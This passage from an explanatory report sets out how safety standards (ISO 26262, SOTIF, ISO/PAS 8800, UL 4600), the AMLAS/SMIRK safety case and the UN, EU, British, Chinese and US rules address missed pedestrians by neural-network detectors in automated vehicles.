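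The reverse problem arises when the car braked during the recorded drive and passed the pedestrian safely, because the braking may have prevented a collision or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad therefore use data from before the braking began to reconstruct what would have happened without it, though they caution that this reconstruction may not be definitive. Replay counts of missed pedestrians are thus most reliable up to the point where the old and new software would have driven differently.

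## Safety standards, safety cases and approval

Before putting a car on the road, a developer has to connect test results to a claim about the whole vehicle. A safety case is a structured argument that makes this connection, with evidence for each step. Voluntary standards describe what a safety case should contain, and laws determine whether anyone has to approve it before the car is sold.

### Four voluntary standards

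| Standard | Edition | Subject | Meaning for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Faults in electronics and software | A failed memory cell must not disable the detector unnoticed |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Hazards without any fault | The developer must look for scenes in which an undamaged detector misses people |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | AI in road vehicles | The developer must justify the training data, the network and the tests |
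| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Safety cases for vehicles without a human driver | The developer must argue that detection is good enough, and keep checking after release |

ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could prevent harm. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. Hazards below A are classed as "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

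This method assumes that engineers can divide a function into specified parts and test each part against its specification. Si and colleagues object that a neural network does not fit this method, because its behaviour is a statistical approximation learned from data. Nobody specifies what each filter should do. ISO 26262 still applies to the chip and the program that run the network, but if both work correctly and the network misses a pedestrian, there is no fault in the usual sense.

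ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers that case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises its process as a loop. The developer lists hazards, looks for conditions that could trigger them, such as low sun, and changes the system if the risk is too high. The developer then tests the system in known dangerous scenarios and searches more widely for unknown ones. The loop ends when the developer judges the remaining risk acceptable, so the result depends on how well someone can estimate the likelihood of scenarios that no one has found. The process excludes deliberate attacks such as altered traffic signs.

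Si and colleagues also complained that SOTIF dealt mainly with driver assistance, but they meant a preliminary version from 2019. The 2022 edition also covers higher levels of automation.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to machine learning. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish with less agreement among its members than a full standard requires. UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, lists topics that a safety case has to address but does not require any particular road test.

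None of the four sets a maximum rate of missed pedestrians. A company can sell cars without following them unless a law or contract requires it to. However, an approval authority may accept compliance as evidence, and a court may ask why a company ignored them.

### Splitting a requirement between two detectors

Developing a complex network to ASIL D would be very difficult, so a rule in ISO 26262 that lets developers divide a requirement between redundant elements is attractive. The standard calls this ASIL decomposition and allows these combinations:

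| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

If the requirement "brake for a pedestrian in the car's path" is rated D, a developer could build two detectors to level B instead of one to level D, but would still have to integrate them to level D. The limits on random hardware failures for the whole function would also stay the same. The levels describe how rigorous the development is, so rating two networks B does not establish how likely they are to miss a pedestrian.

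Each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself. Two networks under the affirmative rule meet this condition for braking, because either can trigger it. They do not meet it for the requirement "do not brake hard on an empty road", because a false detection by either network would violate that requirement. Under a majority vote of three, no single network can meet the braking requirement, since the other two can outvote it. A developer splitting that requirement among three voting networks must therefore show that any two of them satisfy it, which is a different argument from the one in the table.

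The elements must also be sufficiently independent, which the developer has to show in an analysis of dependent failures. The analysis covers cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another's, and common-cause failures, in which one event disables both. Without this analysis, the split would lower the standard of development for both elements even though a single mistake could still make both fail. Under ISO 26262, duplicating the same software is generally not enough to lower the level, because both copies contain the same design errors.

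For two camera networks, such an analysis would have to include at least the following:

| Shared element | How both networks could fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Neither has learned from people in wheelchairs | Separately collected images |
| Labels | Annotators left out half-hidden children, so both networks learned to treat them as background | Separate annotators and instructions |
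| Camera | Dirt hides a pedestrian from both | Another camera or sensor |
| Chip | Overheating delays both outputs | Separate processors and power supplies |
| Merging software | A programming error discards both boxes | Development to the original level |

Safety engineers know how to check that chips and power supplies are separate, by tracing wires and injecting faults. Independence is harder to establish for training data. Even separately collected images may come from the same sunny cities, and two teams of annotators may follow the same custom of ignoring people below a certain size. ISO 26262 gives no value of the error dependence α at which networks stop being independent enough. But two of the YOLO models in Nagao and Machida's simulated town shared about three quarters of their errors, so it would be hard to defend treating them as independent.

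A split into D and QM may be more practical. The developer treats the network as the QM element and adds a simpler system, built to level D, that can brake for a pedestrian without the network. However, it is difficult to build a simple system that recognises pedestrians well enough.

Decomposition deals with faults, so even a perfect split of the requirement would not address the main problem, misses by a network that has no fault. Those misses fall under ISO 21448, which has no comparable table for dividing a requirement.

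### AMLAS and the SMIRK safety case

Safety cases for commercial cars are mostly confidential. SMIRK is a research system for automatic emergency braking, built so that its safety case could be public. It uses a YOLO network to detect pedestrians and runs in an industrial-grade simulator. Borg and colleagues released the software and the complete safety case for SMIRK's learned component under an open-source licence.

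They followed AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York for arguing that a machine learning component is safe in its intended setting. It has six stages:

1. **Scope.** The team takes the safety requirements for the whole vehicle and decides which of them the network has to satisfy.
2. **Requirements.** It turns them into requirements that engineers can test on the network.
3. **Data.** It specifies the images it needs and collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
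4. **Training.** It trains the network and uses the internal test images to check progress.
5. **Verification.** It tests the finished network on images that have not influenced training in any way.
6. **Deployment.** It installs the network in the complete system and tests whether the vehicle's requirements are met.

Each of the last five AMLAS stages produces an argument, and together these arguments form the network's safety case. AMLAS calls for 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. SMIRK needed a large safety case even though Borg and colleagues chose a minimal operational design domain. A robotaxi would need evidence for many more kinds of road, weather and pedestrian.

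The second stage is difficult because the wording of a numerical requirement determines which failures it exposes. For example, a hypothetical system that processes ten frames a second might be required to detect pedestrians in at least 95% of frames. A detector that misses a random 5% of frames meets this requirement, but so does a far more dangerous one that never detects 5% of people.

Now add the requirement that, in 99% of all sequences of five consecutive frames, the detector may miss a pedestrian at most once. If each frame is missed independently with probability p, the share of sequences that break this rule is

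1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴

At p = 0.05 this is 2.3%, so even the detector with random misses does not meet the requirement, and p would have to fall to about 3.3%. The detector that always misses the same 5% of people fails in 5% of sequences, and that share would have to fall to 1%. The requirement for sequences is therefore rightly stricter for misses that last.

SMIRK also has a monitor that checks for inputs unlike the training data. Such a monitor can stop the system from acting on a doubtful detection. Not acting is less dangerous in driver assistance than in a driverless car because the driver can still brake.

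Borg and colleagues claim that their evidence is sufficient for using machine learning in SMIRK, but they also describe three problems they encountered. One is that a simulator can generate many pedestrians but is a much less convincing source of things that are not pedestrians. Real streets contain statues, posters, bags and shadows that nobody thought to model, so a low rate of false detections on synthetic images may not hold on a road.

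The second problem is that people without training misread the evaluation of object detectors, partly because the results depend on choices such as the IoU threshold. The third concerns the formula used to select the best version of the network. Suppose version A misses 4% of pedestrians and falsely detects pedestrians in 4% of empty images, while version B has rates of 6% and 1%. If the formula adds the two percentages and the lowest score wins, B is selected, with 7 against 8. If a miss counts five times as heavily, A is selected, with 24 against 31. A line of code can thus set the trade-off between safety and needless braking, and Borg and colleagues recommend that the whole team agree on that trade-off.

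Tests on a real vehicle give another reason for caution about simulated evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart with a YOLO network, stereo cameras and lidar, both in a fully virtual environment and on rollers in a laboratory. In the laboratory, YOLO often labelled a panel with a printed picture of a car as a "bed", and it labelled some of the test equipment as a "fridge". The panel had wide white margins, so the test was partly at fault. But the lidar also had problems. As a safety monitor, it was supposed to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot, and it had trouble doing so. Neither the YOLO errors nor the lidar problem had appeared in the virtual tests.

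The simulator could not keep up with real time, and its timing varied between runs, so the tests were not repeatable. If a retrained network gave a different result, the engineers could not be sure that the network was the cause.

### What an ensemble would have to add

SMIRK's safety case is about one detector. For an ensemble, the developer would need it for every member, plus claims about how the members work together:

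| Additional claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Members seldom miss the same pedestrian | Labelled encounters with every member's result, separately for night, rain, children and hidden people |
| Members do not share an avoidable cause of failure | The analysis of dependent failures, including data and labels |
| Merging does not lose correct detections | Tests with loosely fitting boxes and contradictory classes |
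| One member's fault does not disable another | Fault injection, and timing tests on the car's own processor |
| The car responds safely when members disagree | Simulated and track drives that include the planner |

The first claim needs the most data, because testers would have to collect a separate set of about 30,000 labelled encounters for each condition in which they want to show that shared misses are no more frequent than one in 10,000.

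Parts of AMLAS would have to change for an ensemble. In the third stage, the team would specify which training images the members may share, and no member must have used the verification images in training. An image used to train one member but not another is not a fair test of how often the two fail together. In the fifth stage, the team would test the merged output as well as the individual networks.

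Some test methods search for weaknesses with little labelling. DeepXplore, a 2017 method that Borg and colleagues describe, alters images until similar driving networks give different outputs. This quickly finds inputs on which at least one network is wrong. Like other methods that compare outputs, it cannot detect when all the networks miss the same pedestrian.

A developer could also make the weaker claim that one network in the ensemble is good enough on its own, and treat the others as an unquantified extra margin. The developer then does not have to prove that the networks fail independently, but must show that the additional networks do no harm, for instance by outvoting the good one or causing needless braking. This claim is easier to defend, but it gives up most of the reduction in required evidence that made redundancy attractive.

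### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules take the form of two nearly parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries belong to two different agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Parties to that agreement recognise one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the other agreement, from 1998, which has no mutual recognition. A country that votes for a rule under the 1998 agreement must consider adding it to its own law but does not have to adopt it.

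The regulation was not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement on 30 July, and the text counts as adopted unless more than one fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13, object within six months. An official involved in the drafting told AFP that he expected it to enter into force in January 2027.

The UN rules apply to systems at Level 3 and above, which drive without constant supervision, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They do not cover driver assistance such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The manufacturer must show, mainly through a safety case, that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Its other main duties are to maintain an audited safety management system, run credible tests and monitor the system after release, according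 to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that there is no single performance figure to meet. The comparison with a human driver is also open to interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance under which manufacturers explain how they apply the comparison, and no approach is presumed better than another. One company might use crash statistics and another a model of how fast an attentive driver reacts. The two methods could lead to different limits for missed pedestrians, and the authority would have to judge both.

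GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would have the manufacturer describe how the system responds to failures. The response could be redundant or diverse systems, fallback operation, or switching the automated function off. A company with one camera network and a safe way to stop could therefore comply on this point. The amendment would also require the manufacturer to document the limitations of each simulation tool, which is directly relevant to problems such as those of the golf cart.

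### Approval in Europe, China and the United States

In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles in predefined areas or on predefined routes, and to automated parking. An authority approves a vehicle type before sale. Like ISO 21448, the regulation treats "false/missed detection" as a hazard that can arise without a fault. It also requires the vehicle to respond appropriately to pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users, among others.

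It sets no maximum rate for missed detections. The manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, taking into account available information on accidents, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art, and the authority assesses the result. The vehicle must also diagnose its own faults, but this requirement gives little protection against missed pedestrians, because an undamaged network can still miss them.

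In the EU, fully automated vehicles still fall under a small-series scheme that allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) laid down the technical requirements for lifting this limit, starting with automated valet parking at no more than 30 km/h.

The parking rules are unusually specific about detection. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" behind a curve, on a ramp and in the middle of a parking space, and the car has to stop for it. The authority sets the pass criteria, but the manufacturer specifies the object, which is defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The tests could therefore omit a toddler smaller than the declared object, even though the system must avoid all collisions with road users in its path. The regulation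 allows an authority to demand additional scenarios, which can close this gap.

EU member states still decide where automated vehicles may operate. Committees of the European Parliament have backed common minimum requirements and mutual recognition of national authorisations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*. That vote covers only Parliament's position for negotiations with the governments. The full Parliament is expected to consider the position in December 2026.

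Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, a vehicle will need authorisation as self-driving, and a company will be legally responsible for how it drives. The Act requires a statement of safety principles that aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act sets no detection rate and does not require redundant detectors. It leaves much of the detail to later regulations, and in 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Britain also belongs to the 1958 agreement, and Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads.

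China is preparing a mandatory national standard based on the global rules. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that it will contain more detailed technical requirements for Levels 3 and 4. The draft was complete and going through approval in June 2026, according to 王's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026). The draft includes standardised test scenarios and separate minimum requirements for different levels of automation. If these contain numerical limits for detection, China would go further than the UN text.

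The United States does not approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and demand recalls afterwards. No federal standard limits how often automated driving systems may miss pedestrians or requires redundant networks. A 2024 rule on emergency braking adds track tests with pedestrian dummies, with compliance originally required from September 2029. States can impose their own conditions, and California requires permits for testing and deploying driverless cars.

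| Jurisdiction | Status in late 2026 | Limit on missed detections | Redundant detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation | Expected in force in January 2027 | None | One possible response to failures |
| European Union | In force since 2022, extended in 2026 | None; manufacturer sets acceptance criteria | Manufacturer describes its fallback strategy |
| Britain | Act passed, full implementation planned for 2027 | None in the Act | Not prescribed in the Act |
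| China | Mandatory standard in preparation | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
| United States | Self-certification | None | Not required |

### When a good argument rests on weak evidence

The main objection to this approach is that a safety case can be complete and logical while its evidence is poor. Si and colleagues, for example, take a detector with an average precision of 90.2%, have it vote over three frames and calculate a result of 97.3%. The calculation wrongly treats average precision as the probability of detecting a pedestrian and consecutive frames as independent. The 97.3% figure could still appear as evidence at the bottom of a safety-case diagram in which every other step is sound.

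In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that people had assumed the type was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A developer whose networks have driven for years without a serious crash could make the same assumption.

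Defenders of safety cases reply that an independent assessor should look for such errors. Both EU and UN rules provide for outside assessment. This helps if the assessor can examine the evidence directly. An auditor who checks only whether a company has a procedure for measuring shared errors will not find out that α is 0.6. To judge an ensemble, the assessor needs each member's result for every labelled pedestrian, and preferably a set of test images the company has never seen.

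A second reply is that monitoring after release can expose a false claim. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the assumptions of a safety case still hold. Suppose the case claims that at most one pedestrian in 10,000 is missed by both of two camera networks, and the fleet passes a million pedestrians a month. The claim allows about 100 shared misses a month. If lidar reveals 160, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the company has to revise the case. The count is a minimum, because it leaves out people the lidar also missed.

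The data that the law requires may be too sparse for this. Under the EU regulation, the vehicle records the reason, time, place and software version for events such as emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and failures. If both networks miss a pedestrian but the car does not hit that person, this may not trigger any of these events, and the required data do not include the outputs of individual networks. A manufacturer can voluntarily record more, and would need to if its safety case depends on the networks failing separately.

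An approval may no longer apply after a network is retrained. In the EU, software has an identification number linked to its type approval, and UN rules on updates require the manufacturer to assess whether a change affects the approved system. For an ensemble, this assessment should rest on a new measurement of how often its networks miss the same pedestrians or vehicles. If the change does affect the approved system, the authority has to extend the approval or grant a new one.

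Repeated testing on the same verification images also makes a pass less reliable as evidence. Suppose an inadequate network has a 5% chance of passing the final test by luck. If a team tests 20 inadequate versions and their results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 64%. Real versions resemble one another, so the probability would usually be lower, but the images have still influenced which network the team selects. AMLAS requires verification data that have had no such influence, so a company that retrains every few weeks would need a steady supply of newly labelled encounters.

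An update can also introduce the same detection fault to every car in a fleet within days. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the next version of the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For a faulty network, such a plan might involve restoring the previous version or restricting the cars to daylight and low speeds until the developer has retrained the network.
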